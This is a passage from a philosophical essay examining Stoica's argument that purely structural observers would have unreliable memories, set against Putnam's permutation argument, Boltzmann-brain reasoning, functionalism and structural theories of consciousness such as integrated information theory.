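The two descriptions have equal weight, so P = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, which is no better than guessing. If the observer remembers n independent properties of this kind, there are 2ⁿ descriptions, and all her memories are correct in only one of them. For 20 properties, the probability that they are all correct is less than one in a million. On average, half of her memories are correct, but only by chance.

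Stoica also puts the third step in terms of what the observer should believe. If she is only a structure, she can't tell whether she is the original or one of the copies, so she should consider each equally likely. In this version, he gives the probability that her knowledge is correct as zero, although he also compares such knowledge to a random guess. The two answers probably come from different ways of counting. If we include environments in which the apple is in a superposition of red and green, it is definitely red in a vanishingly small share of them. The share in the example rises to one half if we count only environments in which the apple's colour is definite. Stoica concludes that the memory contains no information about the apple under either way of counting.

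### Which property does the copy remember?

A natural reply to the two-colour example is that the apple's state is |R⟩ in both descriptions, and C has the value +1 for that state whatever we call it. The copy's memory is then correct if it means that C has the value +1.

Stoica answers that the copy remembers a colour, and that colour is represented in the copy's description by −C, not C. C still has the value +1, so −C has the value −1, which means that the apple is green. He gives the same answer for position. If an observer remembers that an object's coordinate x has a certain value, the copy's memory is about the operator that represents x in the copy's description, not the one that represents x in ours.

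This follows from the assumption Stoica is trying to refute. If structure alone gives operators their meaning, then the copy, which has the same structure as the observer, is as entitled as she is to decide which operators represent position and colour. We can't reject the copy's choice in favour of our own, because a structural account provides no reason to prefer ours.

### From ignorance to a refutation

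People who go into the kitchen usually find the apple they remember, and Stoica treats this as evidence against structural accounts rather than concluding that we know nothing. If our memories were no better than guesses, we should expect the world to stop making sense at any moment. He calls every time this doesn't happen "a subtle reminder that we are more than the structure". He thinks it far more likely that the copies with false memories are not observers than that we have always been lucky.

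This is why Stoica rejects the view that all the readings of the state vector are real worlds. He argues that the view leads to a testable prediction about our memories, and that the prediction is false.

Stoica argues that the laws of physics don't guarantee that an observer's memories match the world. Most people would say they match because the things we remember left traces in our brains, as the apple did when the woman saw it. But the laws are reversible, so they give no reason why we should remember the past but not the future. They also allow a brain in any state to exist in any environment, and in most of these combinations its memories are false.

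Physicists usually explain reliable memories partly by the very special, low-entropy state in which the universe began. Roger Penrose estimated the probability of such a state at one in 10 to the power 10¹²³. Stoica accepts that our memories depend on this special beginning, but he argues that the same initial state looks ordinary in most other descriptions, so it doesn't make memories reliable there. The copies in those descriptions are much like Boltzmann brains, except that they exist whenever a real observer does and don't need a rare fluctuation to produce them.

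Stoica says much the same about natural selection. An animal with false beliefs about its surroundings would probably die soon, and so would a copy with false memories. But a moment later, other descriptions would contain new copies of every living observer, and most of their memories would be false too.

### Classical worlds

Stoica argues that his theorem doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of all the particles make up the state, and a canonical transformation replaces them with other quantities. Some of these transformations leave the form of the law unchanged.

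A weight on a spring is a simple example. With position q, momentum p and suitable units, its energy is (p² + q²)/2, and it moves according to

dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q.

Now define q′ = p and p′ = −q. The energy is (p′² + q′²)/2, and the new quantities obey the same equations:

dq′/dt = p′ and dp′/dt = −q′.

Suppose the weight is momentarily at rest at q = 1. Then q′ = 0 and p′ = −1, so in the new description the weight is passing through the middle at full speed. If the spring doesn't interact with the observer, changing the description this way doesn't affect the quantities that describe her. She remembers that the weight is at rest, which is true in one description and false in the other. The change is equivalent to a time shift for the spring but not for her, so it alters more than the dates of events.

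The general proof uses a way of writing classical mechanics in quantum notation that Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann developed in the early 1930s. Each classical state becomes a basis vector in a Hilbert space, and canonical transformations become unitary transformations that map basis vectors to basis vectors. Stoica thinks the three steps still work under these restrictions. He also argues that pilot-wave theory, which adds particles with definite positions to the quantum state, faces the same problem, because we can transform the particles and the wave together.

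Stoica also gives a more direct classical argument. According to a theorem by W. M. Boothby, for any two states with the same number of degrees of freedom, there is a canonical transformation that connects them. This gives the first step of the proof but not the second, because such a transformation generally changes the law.

### Where could observers exist?

The theorem implies only that some copies are not observers. Stoica also argues that observers can exist in essentially one description. Suppose two descriptions gave the apple different colours and both contained observers. An observer who knew only her own structure couldn't tell which description was hers, so she couldn't know the apple's colour.

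People's actual memories rule out few descriptions, because nobody remembers more than a tiny part of the world. Stoica therefore adds the premise that an observer could learn any physical property with the right experiment. If so, all descriptions that contain observers must agree about every measurable property and can differ only in ways that no experiment could detect, such as where we place the origin of coordinates or which reference frame we call stationary. Physicists already treat such descriptions as different ways to state the same facts. So at most one family of descriptions contains observers, and all its members agree about the apple.

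In all other descriptions, the copies would be zombies, which have the same structure as a conscious being but no experience. Philosophers usually imagine zombies in another possible world, but Stoica's are in our own world and in the same physical state as we are, only in a different description. Since structure can't distinguish them from us, he attributes the difference to the intrinsic nature of things.

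### How this differs from Putnam's argument

Stoica's argument resembles Putnam's permutation proof, but neither of his two main papers on the subject cites Putnam or Newman. The earlier one does cite *The Analysis of Matter*, the book by Russell that Newman criticised. Both Putnam and Stoica leave the world as it is and change what represents what, but they keep different things fixed:

| | Putnam's permutation | Stoica's transformation |
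|---|---|---|
| What changes | What words refer to | Which operators represent which properties |
| What stays the same | The truth value of every sentence | The observer's structure and the law of change |
| What is wrong with the memory | It has no fixed reference | It is true only by chance |

Under one of Putnam's permutations, the woman would never be surprised when she looked, because her words for looking and finding change their reference along with "apple" and "table". Stoica keeps the content of her memory the same in every description but lets the colour of the apple vary, so her memory is true in some descriptions and false in others. A copy of her that checked the apple could be surprised.

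In the two-colour example, whether the memory is true depends on what the copy's word "red" refers to. If it referred to the state in which C has the value +1, the memory would be true in both descriptions, but the word would refer to red in one and green in the other. This is close to what happens in Putnam's proof. Stoica's argument leads to false memories because he holds that "red" refers to red in the copy's own description.

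Stoica therefore needs the copy's memory to be about something definite, and Putnam's argument suggests that structure alone can't provide this. A memory with no fixed reference can't be false, so the two criticisms can't both be true of the same memory. If Putnam is right about structural minds, Stoica's copies are not mistaken about the apple, but they don't know its colour either.

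## Does the quantum argument against structural observers succeed?

Stoica's theorem requires a law-preserving transformation that changes the apple's colour but not the observer's memory of it. The main published criticism of his work, by Soulas and colleagues, doesn't address this requirement. They object to his earlier result about space and subsystems because there he transforms the division into subsystems but not the state vector. In the theorem about observers, he introduces that mismatch deliberately to turn a red apple green. Nobody seems to have published a check of the theorem's first two steps, so the calculations below are new, though short enough to verify by hand.

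### Does the memory change along with the apple?

To show that suitable transformations exist, Stoica relies on his lemma about swapping the result of a measurement. Suppose the property A is +1 for a red apple and −1 for a green one, and the observer's memory is the position of a pointer. In suitable units, the pointer starts at 0, and looking at the apple moves it to −1 if the apple is red and to +1 if it is green. The transformation S in Stoica's lemma reverses both the property and the pointer, so it turns

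|red, −1⟩ into |green, +1⟩.

The apple is now green, but the observer also remembers a green one. A false memory would require |green, −1⟩.

We might try to transform only the apple. Let T act on the apple, and let 1 stand for leaving the pointer as it is. The interaction that moves the pointer is proportional to A⊗p, where p is the pointer's momentum, and

(T⊗1)(A⊗p) − (A⊗p)(T⊗1) = (TA − AT)⊗p.

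T preserves the law only if this is zero, which means that T commutes with A. But then TAT† = A, and the apple has the same colour in both descriptions.

Stoica later suggested that there is plenty of freedom to transform the particles outside an observer without changing her own positions and momenta. For ordinary matter there seems to be very little. Her body consists of charged particles, and the force on each of them depends on the electric potential of everything outside her,

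Φ(r) = Σₖ qₖ/|r − xₖ|,

where r is the position of her particle, and qₖ and xₖ are the charges and positions of the particles outside. A transformation that leaves r alone and preserves the law must leave Φ(r) unchanged for every possible r. But the potential at every point determines where all the charges are. The electrons and nuclei of the kitchen table therefore stay in the corner.

Stoica also allows transformations that change the observer's own operators, as long as her state looks the same afterwards. One of these does produce a false memory. Let R reverse the property and reflect the pointer about −1 instead of 0:

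R|λ, ζ⟩ = |−λ, −2 − ζ⟩.

Red and green apples push the pointer in opposite directions, and R exchanges the colours and the directions together, so it preserves the law. It also turns |red, −1⟩ into |green, −1⟩, as the theorem requires. But it changes the past as well:

| Transformation | Apple | Pointer before looking | Pointer after looking | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | 0 | −1 | correct |
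| S | green | 0 | +1 | correct |
| R | green | −2 | −1 | false |

After R, the pointer was already at −2 when the observer looked, and the green apple pushed it up to the mark for red. Every false memory in this model must likewise begin with a pointer that is not at 0, because a law-preserving transformation yields a history that obeys the same law, and under that law a pointer that starts at 0 ends at the correct mark. So the copies who misremember the apple differ from the original observer in more than their surroundings, since their memory pointers were already away from 0 before they looked.

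Renumbering the colours, as Stoica does when their values don't come in opposite pairs, doesn't change this. Suppose red has the value 1 and green the value 2, so that a green apple moves the pointer twice as far as a red one. If we renumber the values as −1 and +1 and apply S, the pointer moves the wrong distance and the law no longer holds. We can restore the law by doubling the pointer's reading whenever we turn red into green, but then a correct memory of red becomes a correct memory of green.

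### Which worlds can a law-preserving transformation connect?

The measurement model is very simple, and a realistic world might allow more. In any world where the possible energies are discrete, a law-preserving transformation can turn |ψ⟩ into |ψ′⟩ if and only if every energy has the same probability in both states.

To prove this, divide each state into parts, one for each energy. The squared length of a part is the probability of that energy. If S commutes with the Hamiltonian, it turns each part of |ψ⟩ into the part of |ψ′⟩ with the same energy, and since S preserves lengths, the probabilities are equal. Conversely, suppose the corresponding parts have equal lengths. For each energy, we can rotate one part into the other while leaving vectors of every other energy unchanged. Together, these rotations form a unitary transformation that commutes with the Hamiltonian.

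Physicists use similar tests for other symmetries. *The theory of manipulations of pure state asymmetry* (2011) gives an example with rotations about an axis, where |m⟩ is a state with m units of angular momentum. No unitary transformation that respects the symmetry can turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|2⟩ + |3⟩)/√2, although both are equal superpositions of neighbouring states. The paper also proves that a symmetric unitary transformation can turn one state into another exactly when some unitary transformation, symmetric or not, turns every rotated version of the first state into the matching version of the second. If we apply this idea to time instead of rotation, two connected worlds must have moved equally far from their starting states after any given interval.

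Stoica's theorem about observers says that the environment of a copy can appear to be in any possible state. This is too strong, because in his reply to Soulas and his co-authors, Stoica lists the probabilities of the energies among the quantities that law-preserving transformations leave unchanged. Suppose a woman remembers that she has just boiled a litre of water. If the water were at 20 °C and everything else were the same, the world would contain about 335 kilojoules less energy, so no law-preserving transformation connects those two worlds.

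Stoica needs only one world in which the water is cold, and something else in that world could be hotter to keep the average energy the same. But more than the average energy has to match. Suppose the observer's brain has m independent states, her environment has n, and no two energy levels of the whole system are equal. If we keep the exact state of her brain and vary the state of the environment, we can adjust 2n − 2 numbers. The test imposes mn − 1 conditions on them, which is more than 2n − 2 for any brain with at least two states. Some of the conditions are redundant if the brain and the environment don't interact, but in general there is no reason to expect a solution other than the original environment.

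This counting doesn't rule out approximate copies, and there may be very many of them. An approximate copy is enough, because the woman would still be the same observer if a few of her atoms had moved. But the test does show that we need an argument beyond the lemma to establish that copies exist.

### Are the copies only the same world at other times?

We can say more about these copies if the world's state space has finitely many dimensions and no two of its energies are equal. A law-preserving transformation then only multiplies the component at each energy by a phase. The passage of time also multiplies each component by a phase, e^(−iEt). If the energies are also rationally independent, meaning that integer multiples of them add up to zero only if every multiplier is zero, then by a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, the phases produced by time will at some point be as close as we like to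 any phases we choose.

If one clock hand goes round once an hour and another once every √2 hours, they never return to exactly the same pair of positions, but they eventually come close to every pair. Similarly, in this kind of world, every law-preserving transformation is nearly the same as letting the world run for some length of time. Stoica stresses in his argument about change that letting the world run is itself a law-preserving transformation.

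A copy with false memories is then a system that forms at another time in our own description of the world. It is a Boltzmann brain, since its memories record nothing that happened. In the long run, the phases spend equal times in regions of equal size, so under the uniform measure the share of descriptions with some feature equals the share of time during which the world has that feature. Stoica's probability P becomes the proportion of the moments when a brain like the woman's exists at which its memories are right.

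Cosmologists have worried about that proportion for other reasons. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll compares a universe that lasts about as long as ours has existed with one that lasts until its states begin to recur. The shorter-lived universe contains almost no Boltzmann brains, while the other contains about e^(10¹²²), so many that ordinary observers are a vanishingly small minority. A photograph in an ordinary camera matches the scene in front of the lens because both came from the same orderly past. If a camera forms by chance with a picture in its memory, the rest of the universe is almost certainly still in equilibrium, because producing the pictured scene as well would take a far larger fluctuation.

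Carroll points out that a world with finitely many dimensions would go through such fluctuations if it lasted forever. Anyone who believes in a world like this therefore has to deal with Boltzmann brains, whether or not observers are only structures. Stoica's proposal that observers exist in only one family of descriptions would not remove these brains, because they exist in our own description. On this point, his argument gives no reason to prefer his view to a structural one.

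The time shifts are mostly extremely long. For ten qubits there are 1,023 phases to match, ignoring an overall phase that makes no difference. Even if each phase only had to fall within a given tenth of a full turn, all of them would do so at once for one part in 10¹⁰²³ of the time. If the universe doesn't last long enough for these shifts, most of the copies belong to states it never reaches. A structural account could then restrict itself to what happens during the universe's lifetime, but Stoica would insist that the alternative descriptions exist now, whatever happens later.

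Symmetries complicate the result. If several states have the same energy, a law-preserving transformation can exchange them. This exchange isn't a time shift, because the passage of time multiplies all of them by the same phase. Some exchanges are harmless, such as rotating the whole world, but others can make an observer's memory false. In the example where an apple has the same energy whether it is red or green and doesn't interact with the observer, exchanging the colours has this effect. But she could never have seen that apple. Once light from it affects her differently depending on its colour, a transformation that exchanges the colours generally has to change her too. Systems that never interact cause a similar complication, because we can shift one of them in time without the other.

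Continuous energies are a more serious limit. A free particle can fly away and never return, so the world no longer comes close, over time, to every state that law-preserving transformations can reach. Stoica works in an infinite-dimensional space, and his measurement model has continuous energies. In such worlds, his copies could be states that the world never comes close to. But they would still have to obey the law, so in the measurement model their false memories would still come from a pointer that didn't start at 0.

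Cosmologists already disagree about which descriptions to take seriously. Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argued that our expanding universe may settle into an unchanging quantum state, in which no brains would form. Seth Lloyd showed that one can divide even an unchanging state into histories full of events. Carroll notes that if all such histories really happen, almost every cosmological model contains Boltzmann brains. Stoica likewise obtains his copies by counting every description that obeys the law.

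### Should every description count equally?

The third step of the theorem requires a uniform measure over the possible environments, but no uniform probability distribution exists over the unit vectors of an infinite-dimensional space. Every basis vector would have to receive the same average weight, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to one. Stoica's proportion is therefore undefined unless he restricts the environments further or chooses another measure. A uniform distribution does exist in finitely many dimensions, but the environments must still pass the energy test, so they are not uniformly distributed over everything the observer might imagine.

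Even where a uniform measure exists, we need a reason to use it as a probability. Carroll retells an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki that casts doubt on using it this way. Suppose biochemists conclude that there is an even chance of intelligent life on Jupiter, and that if it exists, there are a trillion Jovians. If we assume we are equally likely to be any intelligent being in the solar system, the fact that we are human lowers the chance of Jovians to less than one per cent, even though we haven't looked at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki concluded that a theory of the universe should come with a separate hypothesis about which of its observers we are likely to be. A structuralist could then accept all Stoica's copies and reject only the uniform distribution over them.

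Stoica replies that any other measure would introduce preferred descriptions "by a sleight of hand". Carroll similarly criticizes cosmologists who accept a universe full of Boltzmann brains but give them no weight. Their weighting depends on whether an observer's memories are accurate, which the observer can't check. Carroll prefers to give equal weight to all observers who have the same data, including the same apparent memories. That rule lets us believe in Jovians, since our data show that we aren't Jovians, but it doesn't let us discount Boltzmann brains with memories like ours.

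Stoica's reply is good against a measure chosen only because it gives the right answer, but less convincing against one based on a structural difference between the descriptions. In our description, the universe began with very low entropy. Low initial entropy is a relation between the state vector and the operators for position and momentum, so a structuralist may use it to single out a family of descriptions. Nobody has shown that it selects only one family, but a structuralist can rely on it without assuming an intrinsic nature.

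Stoica objects that the same initial state looks ordinary in most other descriptions. The energy test limits which states it can look like, but he is probably right that descriptions with a special beginning are rare. Their rarity doesn't show that they have the same structure as the others.

Natural selection can't replace the special beginning. Stoica objected that new mistaken copies appear as fast as the old ones die. Carroll argues more generally that an appeal to evolution already assumes the low-entropy past. Evolution is the best way to make a brain in a world like ours, which is far from equilibrium because of how it began. Starting from equilibrium, though, a single brain is enormously more likely to form by chance than a whole biosphere in which brains could evolve.

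### Do mistaken duplicates defeat knowledge?

Suppose a factory makes one working thermometer and a million dummies with needles painted at 20 degrees. The working one hangs in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. Its reading carries information about the room because it would have been lower if the room had been colder, and the dummies in a warehouse don't affect that. But if someone mixed all the thermometers together and handed you one at random, you would have no reason to trust its reading.

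A reliabilist, who thinks knowledge depends on how a belief was produced, will say that the woman is like someone reading the thermometer on the wall. Her memory came from seeing the apple, and if the apple had been green, she would have remembered a green one. There may be any number of copies elsewhere whose memories came about differently, but they are no more relevant than the dummies in the warehouse. In his third step, Stoica treats her as someone who has received a thermometer at random. He has to show that she is in that position before he can conclude from the existence of mistaken copies that she lacks knowledge.

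Physics doesn't settle which comparison is right. McQueen and Müller (2026) point out in *Realism about the external world* that a complete description of the universe may include how many ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains there are, but not how confident we should be that we are one or the other. For that we need a principle from outside physics, usually Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every observer whose situation we can't distinguish from our own. No experiment could test the resulting probabilities in a way other people could check.

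Markus Müller is a radical structuralist who rejects the principle. On his view, algorithmic idealism, an observer at any moment is just a pattern that a string of bits can represent, and the pattern isn't located in any world. The woman is not one of the brains that contain her pattern, so it makes no sense for her to ask which of them she is. McQueen and Müller compare this to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right. What she should expect next depends on which continuation of her pattern is simplest, meaning the one that the shortest computer program could produce. Ordinary life is a simpler continuation than the sudden disintegration of everything around her, so she should expect ordinary life, however many Boltzmann brains share her pattern.

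Müller's view shows that a structural account of the observer need not lead to counting copies. It avoids this by denying that an external world exists at the fundamental level, though it predicts that observers will usually find their experience as orderly as if they lived in one. Kelvin McQueen, his co-author and critic, doubts that the theory is coherent. It assigns a probability to what an observer will become, but it isn't clear what passes from one state to the next. If selves exist in addition to the patterns, we can count them, but the solution relied on there being nothing to count. If a self is only a series of connected states, McQueen thinks something physical has to connect them.

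Reliabilism avoids these difficulties, but it doesn't deal with every case. Chalmers argued that even someone who really sees a cat should lose confidence after a reliable authority says that half of all people have received a hallucination drug. If the woman had equally good evidence that most observers in her position were mistaken, her own reliable memory might no longer be enough. But in Chalmers's example, we can trust the authority whether or not we have taken the drug, whereas the woman's evidence for the copies is quantum theory, which she knows from books, lectures and experiments that she remembers.

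### An argument against its own evidence

Carroll uses this circularity to reject theories on which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. If you conclude from physics that you are probably a random fluctuation, your knowledge of physics is probably one too, and you have lost your reason for believing it. He calls such theories cognitively unstable. They might be true, but nobody could be justified in believing them, so he recommends giving them a probability at or near zero before looking at any evidence.

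Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, make a related objection. We discovered the laws of physics by assuming that our records of the past are reliable. Someone who uses those laws to argue that the records are unreliable relies on the records to discredit them. In their view, the argument also uses incomplete evidence, because it keeps the laws and leaves out the reliability of the data that supported them.

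Stoica can accept much of this. He argues that our memories would be worthless if the structural account were true, but he does so to refute that account, so the absurdity of the result does not count against his argument. Carroll reasons in much the same way, but he rejects a model of the universe rather than an account of the observer.

But Stoica also claims to have evidence. He thinks that each time the world goes on making sense, we observe something that the structural account made very unlikely. This resembles the usual argument against Boltzmann-brain theories, that they make orderly experience like ours improbable. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule out such theories without appealing to instability.

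An imaginary dialogue in Carroll's article shows why the evidence is weaker than it looks. One scientist tries to prove that she isn't a random fluctuation by waiting a moment and checking that the radiation left over from the Big Bang is still there. She finds it. Her colleague answers that in a universe of random fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers making this check successfully is also a random fluctuation. Stoica's copies likewise have all the woman's memories, including her memories of going into the kitchen and finding the apple. If the copies make her memory of the apple worthless as evidence, they also make her memory of having checked worthless.

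Stoica's better argument is therefore that nobody could rationally believe in a world where most observers like us are mistaken. This counts against four assumptions taken together: that an observer is only a structure, that every description obeying the law contains real observers, that mistaken copies greatly outnumber the others, and that we should think of ourselves as chosen from them all at random. It gives no reason to reject one of these rather than another. Stoica denies that an observer is only a structure, and concludes that only one family of descriptions contains real observers. But his proof doesn't adequately support the assumption that mistaken copies greatly outnumber the others, and the assumption of random choice rests on a disputed principle. To direct the argument at structural observers in particular, he would need a realistic law of physics and a transformation that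 gives an observer false memories without merely moving her to another time.

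## How can functionalist and structural theories of consciousness respond?

Suppose some of the underdetermination is real. A woman remembers a red apple on her kitchen table, and other systems share her inner structure but have never been near her kitchen. Their apparent memories are false or about nothing in particular. She may still know about her apple if she differs from them in a relevant way, but theories of mind disagree about where that difference would lie.

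### Wide and narrow functionalism

Narrow, or "short-arm", functionalism describes a mental state's role only as far as the senses and muscles. Wide, or "long-arm", functionalism also includes things in the surroundings. Gilbert Harman defended a wide view in the 1980s. A wide functionalist can include the past too, so that a memory's role covers the events that produced it.

On the narrow view, the woman's memory is a state that certain signals from her eyes tend to produce, and that tends to make her say "There's an apple on the table". A Boltzmann brain with the same structure is in the same state. Narrow functionalism therefore does not determine what the state is about, so its defenders often add a separate theory of reference, such as a causal one. Chalmers similarly holds that a system's causal organisation determines what it experiences but not what it knows.

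On the wide view, remembering the apple means being in a state that the apple caused. So a brain that formed by chance doesn't remember the apple, however closely its cells resemble hers.

No functionalist seems to have published an answer to Stoica's theorem, but wide functionalists could give one. The theorem begins with the same observer in two different environments. Even if we count the whole room she is in as part of the observer, as Stoica allows, the kitchen she remembers is still outside the observer. If her memory state includes the apple, we can't change the apple without changing the state.

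The same holds in the model where the woman's memory is a pointer. In that model, the false-memory copy's pointer was already out of place when the copy looked at its green apple. The wide functionalist says this copy doesn't have the woman's memory, because no red apple moved its pointer to the mark for red.

People do misremember, so a wide functionalist can't require every memory to have the right cause. One solution is to define a memory state by its normal cause. If red apples normally produce a certain state, someone who enters that state because of a dream has a false memory of a red apple. But a brain that formed by chance has no history to establish a normal cause, so its state isn't about apples at all. On this view, a creature can have false memories only if it or its ancestors previously had true ones.

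Depending on the rival worlds, causal history can help even if, as one might object, it is only more structure and those worlds may contain an exact counterpart of it. Stoica's transformations preserve the law of change. Suppose another description contains an exact counterpart of the woman, the apple and the whole episode in which she saw it. Her counterpart's apple then has the colour that her counterpart remembers, because the agreement between memory and apple is part of the wide structure, and every copy of that structure has it.

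Putnam's permutations are harder to answer, because they replace causation with another relation that has the same pattern. To exclude them, the functionalist has to mean causation itself, not any relation with that pattern. Ma and Kanai seem to accept something similar when they count causal relations to "natural kinds" in the surroundings as part of a system's structure, since we can't tell from a pattern alone which kinds are natural.

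Wide roles protect memories better than they protect expectations. Two worlds can share the woman's whole history with the apple but differ elsewhere in ways that affect what she finds tomorrow. So a wide definition of memory doesn't answer Stoica's claim that a structural observer should expect the world to stop making sense at any moment.

It is also hard to believe that experience itself is wide. If a brain exactly like the woman's had formed a second ago, many functionalists would expect it to have experiences like hers, because the same things are going on in it now. The brain would then be conscious and seem to remember an apple. She can't tell by introspection whether her memory is real or only apparent, so Stoica can ask again how likely she is to be the original. The wide functionalist would then need the reliabilist's answer, that only the origin of her own memory matters.

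### Patterns that earn their place in explanation

A structuralist could instead deny that every mathematical description of the world contains real observers, using a test that Daniel Dennett proposed in 1991. Dennett held that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them point by point, whether or not anybody has noticed it. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A certain group of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so anyone who knows this can predict a good deal about the grid without working out each cell.

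In 2003, David Wallace applied Dennett's idea to quantum theory. He argued that tigers, tables and the branches of the many-worlds interpretation are real patterns in the quantum state, because theories that include them explain and predict so much. Structuralists could use this argument to reply to Stoica's theorem, though Dennett and Wallace did not do so themselves, since both were writing long before it.

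Dennett's test would count against many of Stoica's descriptions. In most of them the world looks like a system in equilibrium, where nothing like a table or an animal lasts. A copy of the woman's brain would fall apart almost at once, and a theory that included it would predict very little. But while the copy lasts, "there is a brain here" sums up the arrangement of a great many particles, so the test may count the copy as a real but very brief pattern.

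The test also doesn't select a single description. If a transformation keeps the law the same but turns a red apple that someone remembers as red into a green one that someone remembers as green, both descriptions support equally good predictions. We can't choose the simpler one either, because whichever we start from will seem simple. We may need a great many numbers to define the new position operators in terms of the old ones, but we would need just as many to do the reverse. Wallace avoids this difficulty because he and Christopher Timpson assume regions of spacetime at the start and assign a quantum state to each, so they don't have to find the regions in a bare Hilbert space.

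Dennett accepted that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Ma and Kanai similarly point out that we can describe the heart as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator without inventing any of these. If several quantum descriptions pass the test, observers could still have knowledge in all of them, provided that memories and surroundings agree within each one. Such agreement seems likely, because a world with lasting, predictable objects is also well suited to reliable records. But nobody has proved it, and the structuralist's reply depends on it.

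### An experience as a place in a structure

Some theories of consciousness treat experience itself as structural. They start from the similarities between experiences. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue. According to *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, an experience of a particular shade of red is the experience it is because of how much it differs from every other colour experience.

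Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) proposed neurophenomenal structuralism in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. They define experiences by their similarities and differences, and require the brain activity behind an experience to preserve these relations. Their example is a 2009 brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger. The researchers could use activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to work out which colour someone was looking at. But the similarities between patterns of activity matched the similarities between colours only in two later areas, V4 and VO1. By Fink, Kob and Lyre's standard, the activity in V1 carries information about colour but isn't what colour experience depends on.

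Similarity doesn't always determine which experience is which. Suppose there were only four colours, arranged in a circle as red, yellow, green and blue, with neighbours at distance 1 and opposites at distance 2. If we replace each colour with the next one around the circle, every distance stays the same, so we can't tell from the structure which of the four is red.

Real colours are less symmetrical than the four-colour circle. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people judged the similarity of 93 colours. The researchers matched one person's colours with another's using only the distances between colours, without assuming that red goes with red. The resulting structure seems to be common to people with typical colour vision. If colour space were as symmetrical as the circle, this method could have matched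 one person's red with another's yellow just as well. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre, 2022) relies on structure to reject the idea that two people's colours could be inverted with no other difference between them.

### Which relation is similarity?

Newman's objection applies even without symmetry. We can take any 93 smells, pair each with a colour, and define the "distance" between two smells as the distance between their colours. The smells then have the structure of colour space. If a theory specifies only that some relation gives a creature's experiences this structure, we can learn from it only how many experiences the creature can have. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, points out that we can avoid the problem for humans by saying which relation we mean, since other people know what it is for two colours to look alike. We can't do this with an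 animal, or with a language model that uses words differently from us, so a theory meant to cover them has to describe their experiences in abstract terms.

Kleiner solves the problem by changing what it means for experience to have a structure. It isn't enough that a relation R exists. There must also be an experienced property that corresponds to R, such as the property two colours have when they look alike. Kleiner arrives at the right correspondence by strengthening a weak condition:

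1. Some experienced property goes with R. This is too weak, because any experienced property would do.
2. The property also involves the same number of things as R. This is still too weak, since looking alike and looking equally bright both involve two colours.
3. The property persists through exactly those changes of experience that preserve R.

Suppose the relation R holds between red and orange and between green and turquoise. Someone who looks at a red patch beside an orange one, and then at a green patch beside a turquoise one, sees two patches that look alike each time. When they look at red beside blue, R doesn't hold and the patches don't look alike. An arbitrary relation that pairs red with orange and yellow with blue fails, because these two pairs don't seem to share any look that all other pairs lack.

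*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), by Kleiner and Tim Ludwig, introduced the third condition for other reasons, including to prevent two incompatible structures from both counting as the structure of the same experience.

In effect, Kleiner requires an experienced property that belongs to exactly the pairs that R lists. This answers Newman only if there are fewer experienced properties than lists. If every set of pairs counted as an experienced property, we could invent the property as easily as the relation. Kleiner thinks the solution challenges Chalmers's view that we always need something beyond logic to escape Newman, but the notion of an experienced property seems to be such an addition. A theory of consciousness can reasonably include that notion, but someone who wants to explain experience as nothing but structure can't simply assume it.

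Kleiner also concludes that a relation with no symmetry can't belong to the structure of experience. That would exclude "brighter than" among three shades of grey, since we can't swap the greys without disturbing their order, yet people can see which is brighter. The formal definition in Kleiner's appendix doesn't have this consequence, because it requires only that a change turn one related pair into another, as when a dark grey beside a medium one is replaced by a medium grey beside a light one.

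None of this connects experience with the outside world, and that connection is Lyre's concern. The sense organs convert light, sound and chemicals into nerve impulses. Nerve cells there respond to changes and pass on only differences in the rate and timing of impulses. Lyre asks how brain states can then refer to their causes, and calls this "the Newman problem of the brain".

Lyre's answer is close to Russell's. The brain preserves some relations in space and time because the sense organs encode those very relations. Two flashes half a second apart, for example, produce two bursts of impulses about half a second apart. The bursts share more than a structure with the flashes, since in both pairs one event is later than the other. So the brain contains instances of a relation that also orders events in the outside world.

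This account of how we might know such relations is better than Russell's because it rests on how sense organs work. But a brain can contain a relation without representing it, just as books on a shelf can be some distance apart without referring to distance. The correspondence is also rough, since the visual cortex gives far more room to the centre of the visual field than to its edges. Lyre still needs to explain how the brain uses these relations. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context (2024)* supplies part of that explanation, again by relying on causation. It argues that a neural structure matters only if it shapes what people do and report in a way that preserves the structure.

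Lyre's answer, when applied to Stoica's argument, doesn't favour our description over the others. The transformations that preserve the laws leave time unchanged, but each description has its own positions, and a copy's brain has the same spatial relations to its surroundings as our brains have to ours. Lyre's answer would help the copies refer to their own worlds, but it wouldn't show which copies exist or how many have true memories.

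### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues also hold that experience is a structure, but they define that structure by what a single experience contains rather than by how it compares with others. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure (2026)*, someone who sees a hand on a book has an experience composed of distinctions, such as the hand and the book, and relations that bind them. Integrated information theory identifies this structure with the causal powers that parts of a system have over the system itself.

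In the theory, a causal distinction is a group of units whose present state specifies both a cause and an effect within the system, in a way that smaller parts acting separately could not. Distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap. Each distinction and relation has a value φ, which measures how much would be lost by dividing it. Together, the distinctions and relations form a cause–effect structure, and the sum of their φ values, written Φ, measures how much consciousness there is.

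Tononi's group calls the structure "intrinsic" because it exists for the system itself. It isn't an intrinsic nature in Russell's sense, since it consists of relations. The theory isn't functionalist either, because two systems can behave alike but have different causal structures. Its defenders expect that a computer could do everything we do without experiencing anything.

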